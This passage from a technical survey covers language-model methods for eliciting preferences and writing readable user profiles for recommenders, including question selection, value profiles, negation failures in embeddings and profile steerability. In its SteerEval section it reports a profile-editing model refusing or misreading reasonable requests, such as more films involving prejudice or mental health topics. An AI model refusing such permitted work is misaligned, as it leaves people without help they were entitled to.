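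*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* relied on prompting a model to ask good questions and left explicit measures of uncertainty to later work. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NBQ*, short for "next best question", supply a measure, though theirs counts how much of a subject the answers have covered and does not use bits. Their system first writes a large pool of questions and estimates how much the answer to each one would reveal about all the others. It then asks the question whose answer should add the most:

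$$\text{gain}(q_i) = \sum_j \Big( R_{ij} - \sum_k r(a_k, q_i)\, \delta_{kj} \Big)$$

$R_{ij}$ is how much an answer to question $i$ should reveal about question $j$, from 0 to 1. The second part subtracts what earlier answers already revealed, where $r(a_k, q_i)$ is how much an earlier answer $a_k$ overlaps with question $i$, and $\delta_{kj}$ is how much that answer added about question $j$.

Say the news app has only four questions, with these invented values for $R_{ij}$:

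| Question asked | Purpose | Subjects | Exclusions | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Subjects | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Exclusions | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Length | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |

The app starts with purpose, which has the highest total. If the answer reveals exactly what the app expected, it adds 2.2. The remaining questions then lose 2.2 times their overlap with that answer:

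- subjects: 1.9 − 0.5 × 2.2 = 0.80
- exclusions: 1.7 − 0.3 × 2.2 = 1.04
- length: 1.4 − 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.52

The app asks about exclusions next, although subjects had the higher total at the start. If the reader had already complained about murder stories while explaining their purpose, the overlap with exclusions would have been 0.8 instead of 0.3, and the app would ask about subjects. But the formula treats every question in the pool as equally important, and this reader surely cares more about avoiding true crime than about the length of articles.

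Shi and colleagues tested the method on 120 simulated people, using the conversation with each one to answer a hidden questionnaire about them. For job candidates, the method got 87.3% of the answers right after five questions, while Li and colleagues' method, running on GPT-5, got 70.8%. Picking questions at random from the pool got 77.8%, so some of the advantage probably came from having a good pool. For people looking for a partner, the method beat Li and colleagues' by about seven points.

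Training can also teach a model to ask better questions. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) had a model question simulated users, then trained it on the questions that made a good final response more likely. After two rounds, its responses beat those of the original model on 72% of tasks. This method judges a question by how much its answer helps the final response, which suits a chat assistant better than choosing questions to cover a pool of topics.

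Both tests used simulated people whose preferences were settled before the first question. Real people get bored, copy suggestions, and sometimes make up their minds only when asked, so the best questions for them may be different.

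## Writing a profile from past behaviour

If a service already holds years of someone's ratings or listening history, a language model can write the profile from it, so the person doesn't have to answer questions. The service could instead put the whole history in the prompt, but people build up hundreds or thousands of entries. Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization*, point out that sending all of them with every request is slow and expensive, and that models tend to miss details in the middle of a long text. Written profiles also outperformed full histories in *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test of personalised language models, apparently because summarising removed irrelevant entries.

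### From a history to a paragraph

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google writes profiles of viewers on a large video platform. The system drops videos that the viewer reported as a bad experience, groups the rest by topic, and asks a language model to name the viewer's interests from a few titles in each group. When the titles were not grouped, the model often named interests that were too broad. Titles also worked better than the videos' descriptions, which contain a lot of promotional text and music credits.

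Google's larger Gemini models wrote better summaries than its smaller ones, but Ultra did no better than Pro. Running Pro for every viewer would cost too much, so the researchers trained a smaller model to imitate Pro's output. *RECAP* (2026) describes systems that split a history too long for one prompt into segments, summarise each one and merge the results. Some of these systems also track how interests shifted between segments.

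With Google's prompt, the model summarises the viewer's interests and, for each one, suggests new topics the viewer might like, so that the platform doesn't just show more of the same. Wang and colleagues report that viewers were more satisfied and explored more in live tests. But the suggested topics are guesses with no viewing history to support them, so a profile meant for the viewer to read should list them separately.

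### Value profiles

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure how much of the information in a person's past ratings a written profile keeps. A value profile is a natural-language profile limited to the values that explain a person's judgements. One language model, the encoder, reads some of the person's past ratings and lists values or beliefs the person may hold. Another, the decoder, receives that list and a new item, and estimates the probability of each possible rating. The decoder never sees the past ratings, so it can't use anything the list leaves out.

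For example, one question was whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. The decoder assigned a probability of 94% to "immoral" when the profile put the collective good before individual needs, and 92% to "moral" when the profile stressed individual liberty.

To score the decoder, the researchers hold back some of each person's ratings. The loss on a held-out rating is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the person's actual answer, so a confident wrong prediction costs a lot. Usable information is the fall in average loss when the decoder has the profile:

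$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\ln p_{\varnothing}(y_n \mid x_n) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\ln p_{v}(y_n \mid x_n, v_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is an item, $y_n$ is the rating it got, and $v_n$ is the profile of the person who rated it. $p_{\varnothing}$ comes from a decoder trained with no information about people, and $p_v$ from one trained with profiles. The information is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It is called "usable" because the measure counts only what this decoder can extract from the text.

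Suppose the news reader liked both the eel feature and the article about geneticists who identify murderers. The invented numbers below are the probabilities that three decoders gave to "liked".

| What the decoder has | Eels | Genetics | Average loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Profile | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.511 | 0.182 |
| Past ratings | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.294 |

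The profile keeps 0.182 / 0.294, or 62%, of the usable information in the past ratings. It made the prediction for the genetics article worse, perhaps because it mentioned a dislike of crime, but it still counts as informative because it improved the eel prediction by more.

### How much the profiles kept

Sorensen and colleagues used six datasets, covering opinions in the US and the UK, hate speech, toxic conversations, moral judgements and preferences between chatbot answers. They trained the decoder on half the raters in each dataset and tested it on the other half. The two smallest datasets, with fewer than 10,000 ratings each, gave very noisy results (in one of them, profiles seemed to keep 220% of the information), so the conclusions are based on the other four. In the table, "past ratings" means up to 32 of a person's earlier answers, or 16 for DICES, and the profiles are those written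 by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Dataset | Demographics | Profile | Past ratings | Share kept by profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US opinions) | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES (toxic conversations) | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgements) | none recorded | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |

Past ratings were the most informative, followed by profiles and then demographics. The exception was OpinionQA, where the full set of demographics was slightly more informative than the profile, which makes sense for a survey with many political questions. Political ideology alone gave 0.091 nats. The profile and demographics together gave 0.158 nats, as much as 32 past answers.

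*ExpertIVS* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. When models simulated people retaking a survey of values, removing demographics from the prompt lowered accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%. But those models also had a written account of the person's values that was directly relevant to the questions. Demographics probably matter more when a model has to predict preferences on subjects the profile doesn't cover.

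The profiles keep an impressive share of the information in past answers, but that information improves predictions by a fairly small amount. On OpinionQA, the decoder chose the right answer 52.0% of the time with no information, 60.3% with a profile and 62.3% with the past answers. The 94% share for ValuePrism is also weak evidence about people, because the "raters" in that dataset are single values, rights and duties, which are easy to put into words. For actual people, the share is 71% to 76%.

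It is also unclear how individual these profiles need to be. The researchers replaced them with eight shared profiles and gave each person the one that best predicted their past ratings. On DICES, this kept 93% of the information, compared with 71% for profiles written individually, and on OpinionQA it also did slightly better. Most raters there seem to fall into a few camps, such as people who tolerate offensive language and people who don't. On hate speech, however, the shared profiles kept only 46% of the information, so an individual description was worth having.

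A poor profile can be worse than none. On DICES, the decoder's loss was higher with profiles written by two smaller models than with no information. Even a profile that predicts well may be wrong about the person, since different values can lead to the same ratings. The encoder's prompt included the words "it is okay to be speculative", and Sorensen and colleagues warn that the encoder may pick one explanation arbitrarily. They did not ask the raters whether they recognised their values in the profiles.

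A summary also tends to lose a person's writing style. When the decoder had to predict how people would justify their opinions in writing, past examples helped but profiles didn't help significantly, though that dataset was small. *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), which builds simulated participants for online discussions, checked 50 generated profiles by hand. All contained relevant information that the person's user page supported, but the check also found that summarising can remove examples of how someone writes.

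### Can a profile replace someone's reviews?

Ratings of products raise a similar question, and here the case for profiles goes back to *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, by Ramos and colleagues. Their system takes one key feature from each review a person wrote, such as the pool in a hotel review, and ranks the features by how much they seem to matter to that person:

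$$U(f) = |r_f| \times \text{cov}(f) \times \text{sig}(f)$$

$r_f$ is the person's average rating of items with feature $f$, on a scale from −1 to 1, and $\text{cov}(f)$ is the share of their items with that feature. $\text{sig}(f)$ is lower when there is little evidence or the evidence is inconsistent. Suppose a guest reviewed ten hotels, mentioned the pool in four reviews with an average rating of 0.8, and mentioned breakfast once with a rating of 1. Before multiplying by $\text{sig}(f)$, the pool scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and breakfast scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Because the formula ignores the sign of the rating, a feature the guest hated can also rank highly.

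A language model then reads five reviews for each of the top five features and writes a profile of at most 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. GPT-2, a small, old language model, learns to predict the person's rating of an item from the profile and the item's title. On Amazon film reviews, its predictions were off by 0.68 stars on average, compared with 0.69 for matrix factorisation, the classic vector method. On TripAdvisor, it did slightly worse than matrix factorisation.

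In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) take the core claim of Ramos and colleagues to be that profiles can match or beat raw review histories. The original study had mainly compared its system with standard recommenders, so Mamie and van den Bergh reused its profiles and compared them directly with reviews. On Amazon, the average error was 0.784 stars with a profile and 0.763 with reviews. Retraining the original set-up from five other random starting points gave nearly the same accuracy each time.

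That confirms that the two are close, with reviews slightly ahead. But the "review history" in this test contained at most five recent reviews, while a profile could draw on 25, so the result doesn't show that a profile keeps most of the information in a long history.

The reproduction also found a more serious problem, which is that the predictions were barely personal. Mamie and van den Bergh had the model rate 24 items for each of 25 profiles and worked out where the differences in its ratings came from. The profile accounted for 48.5% and the item for 35.5%. Only 16.1% came from the combination of the two, where a match between a person's tastes and an item's content would have to appear. With titles alone, the combination accounted for 4.1%. In effect, the model used the profile to judge how generous a rater the person was. (For the same reason, editing a profile moved the ratings of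 all genres together.)

In a ranking test, each method ranked 100 items for each of 200 people, one that the person had liked and 99 that they had never interacted with. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The profile-based model scored 0.510 with item descriptions and 0.542 without them. Ranking items by popularity scored 0.697, and a matrix factorisation model trained to rank scored 0.806. The original ranking scores had looked much better because they came from ranking only items that the person had already chosen and reviewed.

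Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training rather than the text. Every training example was something the person had picked, so there were no bad matches for the model to learn from. Matrix factorisation trained on the same kind of ratings scored only 0.547, which supports this explanation. However, the reproduction did not train a profile-based model to rank, so it does not show how well one would do.

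### Training a model to write better profiles

A model can learn to write profiles that help choose between items. Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* that there is no single correct profile to copy, so their training rewards a profile when its embedding is close to that of the next item the person chose and far from those of other items. A model trained this way on clothing purchases also wrote profiles that improved recommendations of books and electronics.

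Ju and colleagues also require a profile to be recognisable as one person's. A second model reads the profile and has to pick out something that person did from things other people did. It then does the reverse, picking out the profile that matches a given item. A description such as "enjoys well-made films" would fit almost everyone's viewing, so it would fail the reverse test. The training also penalises long profiles, because otherwise the model writing them learns to add broad statements that make any item look plausible. On a standard set of personalisation tasks, this approach matched or beat methods that need labelled examples for each task.

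### Whether listeners recognise themselves

None of these tests involved asking people how well a profile matched their taste. *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (Sguerra, Epure and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that did, at the music streaming service Deezer. Each of 64 employees rated 17 profiles from 1 to 7 for how well they matched the employee's own taste. Three language models had each written four of these profiles from the employee's listening over the past 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. The other five profiles were of other people. Each profile was based on 15 songs, one for each of the person's most-played artists in that period.

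Listeners rated their own profiles clearly higher than other people's. The length of the period made no significant difference to the ratings, but the choice of model did. Listeners rated Llama 3.2's profiles highest, and some liked that these often named artists and songs, although the prompt discouraged this.

One listener's 15 tracks included songs by Bad Bunny and Shakira, but also sleep music for dogs and a track called "396 Hz Dissolve Negativity". Gemini's profile mentioned that the listener seemed to use music for relaxation, and the listener gave it a 7. DeepSeek's profile left this out and got a 4. Llama's profile mentioned calming music but gave an instrumental cover of a Calvin Harris dance track as an example, and it also got a 4.

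Specialists, who listen to a narrow range of music, rated their profiles higher than people with broad tastes did, probably because 15 songs represent a narrow taste better. Older listeners and fans of older songs also gave higher ratings. How mainstream someone's taste was made no clear difference.

Profiles with more rap also got lower ratings, and profiles with more metal got higher ones. The difference remained after Sguerra and colleagues adjusted for people's long-term tastes, age and degree of specialisation, in case metal fans were easier to describe. The researchers could not tell whether the models describe rap badly or the genre labels given to the models are poor. The size of these effects is uncertain because the study had only 64 volunteers, all from one company, but the direction was the same for all three models.

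In the comments, a regular reggae listener reported finding no reggae in any profile. Another person noticed the absence of carioca funk and Afrobeat, which they loved but seldom played because they didn't know how to find good tracks. A profile without those genres accurately reflects this person's listening history, but a recommender that relied on it would not help them find those tracks.

Listeners' ratings of their profiles were also only weakly related to how well the profiles worked for recommending songs, and for DeepSeek the two were unrelated. For instance, fans of popular tracks got better recommendations but did not find their profiles more accurate. Sguerra and colleagues suggest writing one profile for people to read and another for the recommender. That might improve both, but people would then be reading and correcting a text that doesn't affect their recommendations, which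 defeats much of the purpose of a readable profile.

### Profiles from sound, images and video

The Deezer profiles relied on labels such as genre and country, which can be wrong or missing. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one model to describe each clothing photo, song clip or film trailer, and another to merge the descriptions of a person's items into a profile. Neither model is given titles, product codes or artist names, so they can't rely on what they learned about a famous film during training. A text encoder turns the profile into an embedding, which training aligns with the user embedding of an ordinary recommender. After some further training, that recommender's scoring component uses the embedding to rank the catalogue.

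The researchers tried this with seven recommenders. The table compares the best ordinary result in each domain with the best result from a text profile. The measure, NDCG@100, is higher when more of what people chose appears in the top 100 recommendations and ranks nearer the top.

| Domain | Ordinary recommender | Text profile | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.515 | 0.496 | 4% |
| Clothes | 0.270 | 0.222 | 18% |
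| Music | 0.462 | 0.338 | 27% |

Öncel and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't significantly harm performance. That is fair for films, but for music the method loses a quarter of the score, which is a lot. The missing artist names may be part of the reason, since many people follow particular artists and a description of the sound can't convey that. The method beat TEARS, an earlier system that builds its profiles from written information about items, in all three domains when both used the same recommender. The results also confirm that text profiles can rank well above chance when the model learns to rank, which the reproduction had left open.

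Working from the content also means that a song nobody has played yet can contribute to a profile immediately, through its sound. Writing a profile takes 10 to 13 seconds, but the system does this only when it creates or changes one. Producing recommendations from the profile then takes a fraction of a second.

Purchases and plays show only what people chose, so the clothing and music profiles contain no dislikes. For films, the researchers could use star ratings, and they trained one version on profiles that listed dislikes separately. Only that version responded properly when a profile expressed a dislike.

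### Recent and lasting tastes

A single paragraph also mixes what someone has always liked with what they happened to want last week. Sabouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of LLMs in Temporal User Profiling for Recommendation*, prompted GPT-4o-mini twice for each person, once for recent interests and once for lasting ones. In their example, the recent profile describes heartwarming classics and romances, and the lasting one describes intense dramas and film noir. The system turns each text into an embedding, $r_{\text{short}}$ or $r_{\text{long}}$, and combines them:

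$$e_u = \alpha_u\, r_{\text{short}} + (1 - \alpha_u)\, r_{\text{long}}$$

The weight $\alpha_u$ differs from person to person, and the model learns how to set it. At 0.7, recent tastes would count for 70% of the result.

On Amazon film data, the top ten recommendations from written profiles contained 1.32% of the items people later chose, compared with 1.13% when the embeddings of their past items were simply averaged. This is a 17% improvement, but both figures are very low. For video games, the improvement was only 3%, and splitting the history into recent and older items without writing any text did better than the written profiles (6.93% against 6.65%). Sabouri and colleagues suggest that gamers' tastes are more stable. A simpler explanation is that half the gamers had three games or fewer in their profiles, which leaves little to split.

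For films, splitting the profile in two clearly helped. The top twenty recommendations included 2.23% of the chosen items when the model used both profiles, and 1.78% when it used one general profile. Each of the two also did better alone than the general profile, so the benefit did not come only from giving the model more text.

At Deezer, by contrast, listeners recognised themselves equally well in profiles based on their past month and past year of listening. The two results are compatible, because a listener can find both profiles accurate even if only the recent one helps predict what they will play next.

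A system may not need a second text to capture recent tastes. Tan and colleagues combine a profile of long-term preferences with the person's last ten interactions in their original form. Google instead rewrites a profile once it is out of date. To avoid delays, it does this in the background while the viewer browses, so the profile won't reflect a sudden new interest until at least the next visit.

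## Scoring how well an item fits a profile

Given a text about an item and a text about a person, a system can score how well they match by measuring how close their embeddings are, or by asking a language model to rate the match (LLM scoring). Comparing embeddings takes far less compute, but it often gives high scores to items that the person's text says they dislike.

### Speed against understanding

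Call the profile's embedding $p$ and the item description's embedding $d$. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(p, d) = \frac{p \cdot d}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The top line is the dot product that ordinary recommenders use. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors leaves only their directions, so the result is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

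A service can embed its whole catalogue in advance, so when someone edits their profile, it only has to compute one new embedding and do some multiplication. Öncel and colleagues' system, which also scores items from vectors, took about 20 milliseconds to embed a profile and less than one millisecond to rank 31,046 songs.

LLM scoring is much slower, because the model has to read the profile again with every item. *SteerEval*, which tests whether edits to a profile change film rankings, gives an idea of the cost. Its researchers needed about 40 minutes on one graphics processor to test ten edits with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. Each edit meant scoring 100 films twice, which comes to about 1.2 seconds per score. At that rate, scoring 31,046 songs for one person would take around ten hours. Better hardware would cut this a lot, but LLM scoring still makes most sense for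 a short list that a cheaper method has already picked out. (A service can also train a cheaper model to imitate the LLM's scores.)

A language model can follow conditions in a profile, such as "crime stories only if they are mainly about the science". An embedding has to fit the whole profile into one vector, and words such as "unless" and "nothing" often have little effect on the vector's direction. A language model may also know things about a well-known film that the description leaves out.

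### How a ban can attract what it bans

The news reader wants "more long science articles, nothing about true crime". Suppose each vector has only two entries, one for science and one for crime. "More long science articles" alone might have the vector (1, 0). Adding "nothing about true crime" puts crime words into the text, so the full request might have the vector (0.8, 0.6). These numbers and the ones in the table are invented.

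| Article | Vector | Cosine without the ban | Cosine with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice about a new planet | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Feature on eels | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Geneticists who identify murderers | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Podcast recap about a disappearance | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.11 | 0.68 |

The ban moves the article about murderers from third place to first, because the article and the request now mention a similar mix of subjects. The podcast recap is still last, but its score has risen sixfold.

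Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but many handle negation just as badly. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked. Each pair comes with two queries, one for each document, and a model passes only if it ranks the right document first both times. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time. A model that ignores negation can do worse, because it tends to rank the same document first for both queries.

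OpenAI's larger embedding model passed 22.6% of the pairs, and the best embedding model in the test passed 39.0%. Among language models that read the query and both documents together, the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2, passed 11.4%. A small Llama 3.1 model passed 29.7%, GPT-4o passed 70.1%, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, passed 77.3%. People get essentially all the pairs right. LLM scoring therefore helps with negation only if the model is good enough, and a small one may do worse than guessing.

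### What happens when people edit their profiles

*SteerEval* tested film recommendations for the same weakness. It measures steerability, or how far the results change in the intended direction when a person edits their profile. Llama 3.1 8B first wrote a paragraph about a person's taste based on 50 films they had rated. The researchers then added a sentence asking for more or less of some topic, and ranked the same 100 films with both the old and new profiles. For each film, the scorer received only the title and a short description.

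The topics were 94 tags, made up of 19 genres and 75 content warnings from Does the Dog Die, a website where people vote on whether a film contains things they may want to avoid. A warning counted for a film if more than 75% of voters said it applied. The researchers tried each tag on 10 people, and 50 of the 100 films in each ranking had the tag.

To measure how high the tagged films stood, they used AUC, short for "area under the curve". It equals the share of all pairs of one tagged and one untagged film in which the tagged film ranks higher:

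$$\text{AUC}_t = \frac{\text{pairs in which the tagged film ranks higher}}{50 \times 50}$$

A score of 1 means every tagged film ranks above every untagged one, 0 means the reverse, and a random order gives about 0.5. The table shows how much the edits changed this score on average.

| Method | Asked for more | Asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, added sentence | +0.0636 | +0.0473 |
| LLM scoring, added sentence | +0.0476 | −0.0266 |
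| The same, genres only | +0.1095 | −0.0654 |
| The same, content warnings only | +0.0320 | −0.0168 |
| LLM scoring, whole profile rewritten | +0.0589 | −0.0379 |
| LLM scoring, added sentence, tag facts in film descriptions | +0.1302 | −0.1677 |

When the edit asked for less of a topic, embeddings moved films with that tag up the list. LLM scoring moved them down for 76 of the 94 tags. Multiplying a figure in the table by 50 gives the average number of untagged films that each tagged film passed. With LLM scoring, each fell past only 1.3 on average, which hardly anyone would notice in a list of 100. When the edit asked for more of a topic, embeddings were the better method.

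Rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, probably because a rewrite removes old statements that contradict the new one. Rewriting by hand also takes more effort. Strict wording such as "no" moved films further than mild wording such as "less". Starting from a one-sentence profile made little difference to requests for less and helped somewhat with requests for more.

Content warnings were much harder to steer than genres. For "the dog dies", asking for less lowered the score by only 0.0011. This seems to be mainly because the model lacked information about which films the warnings applied to. When the researchers stated in every description whether the tag applied, the effect of asking for less grew about sixfold overall and tenfold for content warnings. Better item descriptions may therefore help more than a better profile.

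Even when the LLM was given the facts, its scoring did not enforce a ban. On average, a tagged film fell past about eight untagged ones. If the films were evenly mixed at the start, a tagged film would still rank above about 17 of the 50. If a system has data showing that a film contains something the person has ruled out, it should remove the film instead of relying on a lower score.

Safety training caused a different kind of failure. When the language model edited the profile itself, it sometimes refused or misunderstood, especially if the request was for more films involving prejudice, graphic images or some mental health topics. The researchers dropped 53 of their original 128 content warnings because this happened in over a quarter of the responses for each. Such a system might therefore refuse a reasonable request, such as one for serious films about racism. Adding a fixed sentence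 to the profile largely avoids the problem, since no model has to write it. With that method, the average results for all 128 warnings were almost the same as for the remaining 75.

To check whether an edit also damaged the rest of the profile, the researchers included in each ranking the film that the person actually watched next, and compared it with the 49 others that shared its tag status. Its position usually changed by less than one place, but it fell 3.4 places when the person asked for more of a topic and the film was on that topic. There was not much accuracy to lose, because the film started at around 20th out of 50, and a random order would put it at 25th or 26th on average.

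These LLM results probably understate what current models can do, because GPT-4o and o3-mini far outperformed small Llama models on negation. The closest to a newer repeat is *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026), which describes written profiles that Spotify generates for millions of listeners. The researchers added requests to profiles and ranked songs by embeddings. Requests such as "more jazz" raised the share of matching songs in the top 20 from 56% to 74%, and requests for a situation, such as music for falling asleep, had an even larger effect. But "no electronic music" moved the recommendations towards electronic music. A large company's system therefore still failed on negation in September 2026, although this test did not cover LLM scoring.

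Fazelnia and colleagues also found that adding a request to the profile worked better than having a model rewrite the profile, the opposite of SteerEval's result. The different scoring methods may explain this. Contradictions that a rewrite would remove can make a language model's scores less reliable. An embedding mostly reflects which words are prominent, and a rewrite can make the requested genre less prominent.

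### Handling dislikes separately

One repair is to take the dislike out of the request and score it separately. In Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, GPT-4o mini reads a search request and writes a short text, $q_{\text{trap}}$, that names only what the person doesn't want. The system then subtracts each document's similarity to that text from its similarity to the full request $q$:

$$S(d) = s(d, q) - \beta \, s(d, q_{\text{trap}})$$

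The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the news reader, $q_{\text{trap}}$ would be "true crime", with the invented vector (0, 1). At $\beta = 0.1$, the article about murderers still comes first, with a score of 0.92. At $\beta = 0.3$, it drops to 0.78, behind the eels at 0.83 and the planet at 0.80, and the podcast recap falls to 0.39. (The published method also rescales the similarities before subtracting, a step this example leaves out.)

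Kim and colleagues tested the method on 3,452 searches, each with one document the person wanted and one they had excluded. Without a penalty, the excluded document appeared in the top five for 73% to 89% of searches, depending on the embedding model. With $\beta = 0.3$, the range fell to 39% to 54%, and the wanted document was in the top five about as often as before. This is a large improvement for almost no loss, but the penalty still fails too often to work as a ban. Setting $\beta$ to 1 nearly eliminated the excluded documents but also lost many of the wanted ones.

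The penalty also lowers the scores of documents that mention the excluded thing only in passing. For example, a film's page may list an excluded actor in a minor role, and a biology article may mention a murder once. Blunter rules have the same problem on a larger scale. *CoNRec* (2026) notes that many platforms block every category a person has disliked, which often hides too much. Someone who dislikes bulky shoes, for example, still needs to see other shoes.

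For a request like the news reader's, it's probably better to search for "long science articles" with embeddings, then have a language model check each result for true crime. If the search uses the full request, crime stories may fill the short list, and the language model can only reject them. Kim and colleagues found that searching for just the wanted part brought up far fewer excluded documents, but it also missed more of the wanted ones because the shortened request sometimes lost useful context.

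Training can also make an embedding model account for dislikes. Öncel and colleagues trained one version of their film recommender on profiles that included dislikes. When they changed "the user enjoys horror" to "the user dislikes horror", only that version consistently put fewer films of that genre in the top 20.

Deleting every mention of a genre worked without this special training. If a system ranks by embeddings and hasn't been trained to handle dislikes, someone who no longer wants horror films is better off deleting that interest than writing "no horror", which could bring more of them. Even then, other interests in the profile can still bring in horror films. Edits had less effect on drama because about half the films in the catalogue counted as drama.

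### Weighted statements

A single embedding of a paragraph also gives the person no direct control over how much each interest counts. Li, Van den Burg and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling User Agency in Scalable Content Recommendations with Large Language Models*, use a list of separate statements, such as "indie folk music with acoustic arrangements", and give each one a weight. An item's score is a weighted sum, like the one behind the value sliders, except that the statements can be about anything:

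$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k w_k \cos(d_k, c)$$

Here $c$ is the item's embedding, $d_k$ is the embedding of statement $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight.

This only works if a short statement has an embedding close to those of the articles it describes. Li and colleagues used a language model to generate, for each article, interests that might lead someone to read it. For a story about a cryptic post by Rihanna, it generated "Pop music and celebrity news". They then trained an embedding model to place each article near its matching interests, which required no data about users.

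To write a person's profile, a language model guesses the interests behind each item they chose, and the system groups similar guesses into single statements. It then calculates the weights by least squares:

$$\hat{w} = (A^T A)^{-1} A^T b$$

Each entry of $A$ is the cosine between a past item (row) and a statement (column). $b$ contains 1 for each item the person chose and 0 for each one they saw and ignored. The formula finds the weights that produce scores closest to $b$. Counting clicks alone would overrate any topic the service showed often. A language model then looks at items the profile ranked wrongly and revises the statements, up to ten times.

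On news data, the chance that a clicked article ranked above an ignored one was 76.9%, compared with 71.7% for the best competing system. For books, the figures were 69.6% and 66.6%. The news figure dropped to around 55% without the trained embedding model and to 60% without learned weights. The tests were repeated five times, with samples of only 300 people each time.

The researchers also edited the profiles of 100 people. After they added an interest, recommendations on that topic appeared in 88% of cases. After they deleted all the interests related to a topic, recommendations on it still appeared in 15% of cases. Since the weights come from clicks, a reader who opens murder stories late at night could still get a high weight on a statement about crime, but they could see the statement and delete it.

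Li and colleagues left dislikes for future work, but their formula does not rule out negative weights. A "true crime" statement with a weight of −0.3 would work much like the penalty in E-SENS.

### Joining text to learned vectors

Text alone misses patterns that appear only in many people's behaviour, such as which songs tend to appeal to the same listeners. Ordinary recommenders store these patterns in their learned vectors, so several systems combine the two. Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024), in *TEARS*, mix a vector made from a written profile with one learned from ratings:

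$$z = \alpha \, z_{\text{text}} + (1 - \alpha) \, z_{\text{ratings}}$$

During training, the system moves a person's text vector and ratings vector closer together, so that the same component can produce a ranking from either one or any mixture of the two. The weight $\alpha$ sets the mixture, from ratings only at $\alpha = 0$ to text only at $\alpha = 1$.

On Netflix data, the ranking score was 0.509 with text alone, 0.540 with ratings alone and 0.544 with the best mixture of the two. Mixtures also did best on smaller sets of films and books. But replacing the text with counts of each person's genres gave 0.542 on Netflix, so the written profiles added little beyond genre there.

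Penaloza and colleagues also had GPT-4 swap each person's favourite and least favourite genres in the profile. The recommendations followed the change more closely as $\alpha$ increased, but accuracy was highest at a middle value. A service that chooses $\alpha$ for accuracy alone will therefore give people less control than they could have, though it could let them set $\alpha$ themselves.

At Spotify, combining written profiles with behaviour also gave the best predictions of what people would play next. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right track always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. It was 0.937 for written profiles, 0.956 for behaviour and 0.962 for both. Only about 30% of listeners got better predictions than behaviour alone gave.

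Written profiles seem to have a clearer advantage when a system moves to a new kind of product. Tan and colleagues trained their system on clothing purchases and had it pick each person's next book from 100 candidates. It scored 0.323 using a profile and the person's last ten books, while the best conventional recommender trained on clothing scored 0.176. A learned vector is hard to beat when there is plenty of data about the same kind of item. When both kinds of system were trained and tested on electronics, a conventional recommender scored 0.362 and the profile-based system scored 0.200.

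Learned vectors can also help a language model that does the ranking itself. Fazelnia and colleagues trained such a model to order search results. Adding a written profile improved its ranking score by 0.9%, a behaviour vector by 1.7%, and both together by 2.2%. In a second time period, only the combination gave a consistent gain.

Hossain, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?*, found larger effects with a small 3-billion-parameter model. They took vectors for people and items from matrix factorisation and trained two small networks to convert them into the form the language model uses for words. The prompt could then contain a vector for the person and one for each item in their history. They then trained the language model together with the two networks. The table shows how often the next item a person chose was among the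 top five recommendations.

| Items | Language model without vectors | Language model with vectors | Best conventional recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 0.2% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Music | 1.9% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Films | 7.1% | 11.1% | 14.3% |

The vectors helped in every case, but the language model beat the conventional recommenders only on beauty products. The gains over the language models without vectors are probably inflated, because those models saw each item as a code with no title or description. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether the vectors would add as much to a readable profile. Adding them would also bring back the problem that readable profiles were meant to solve, because a person could correct every line of the text and still get recommendations based partly on numbers they can't read or change.

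## Turning a paragraph of tastes into a full ranking

A feed works if the best items come near the top, and the order around position 400 hardly matters. But when fifty people compete for fifty jobs, most of them won't get their first choice, so the system needs each person's ranking of all the jobs, including how much worse each job is than the one above it. Few people would fill in such a list by hand.

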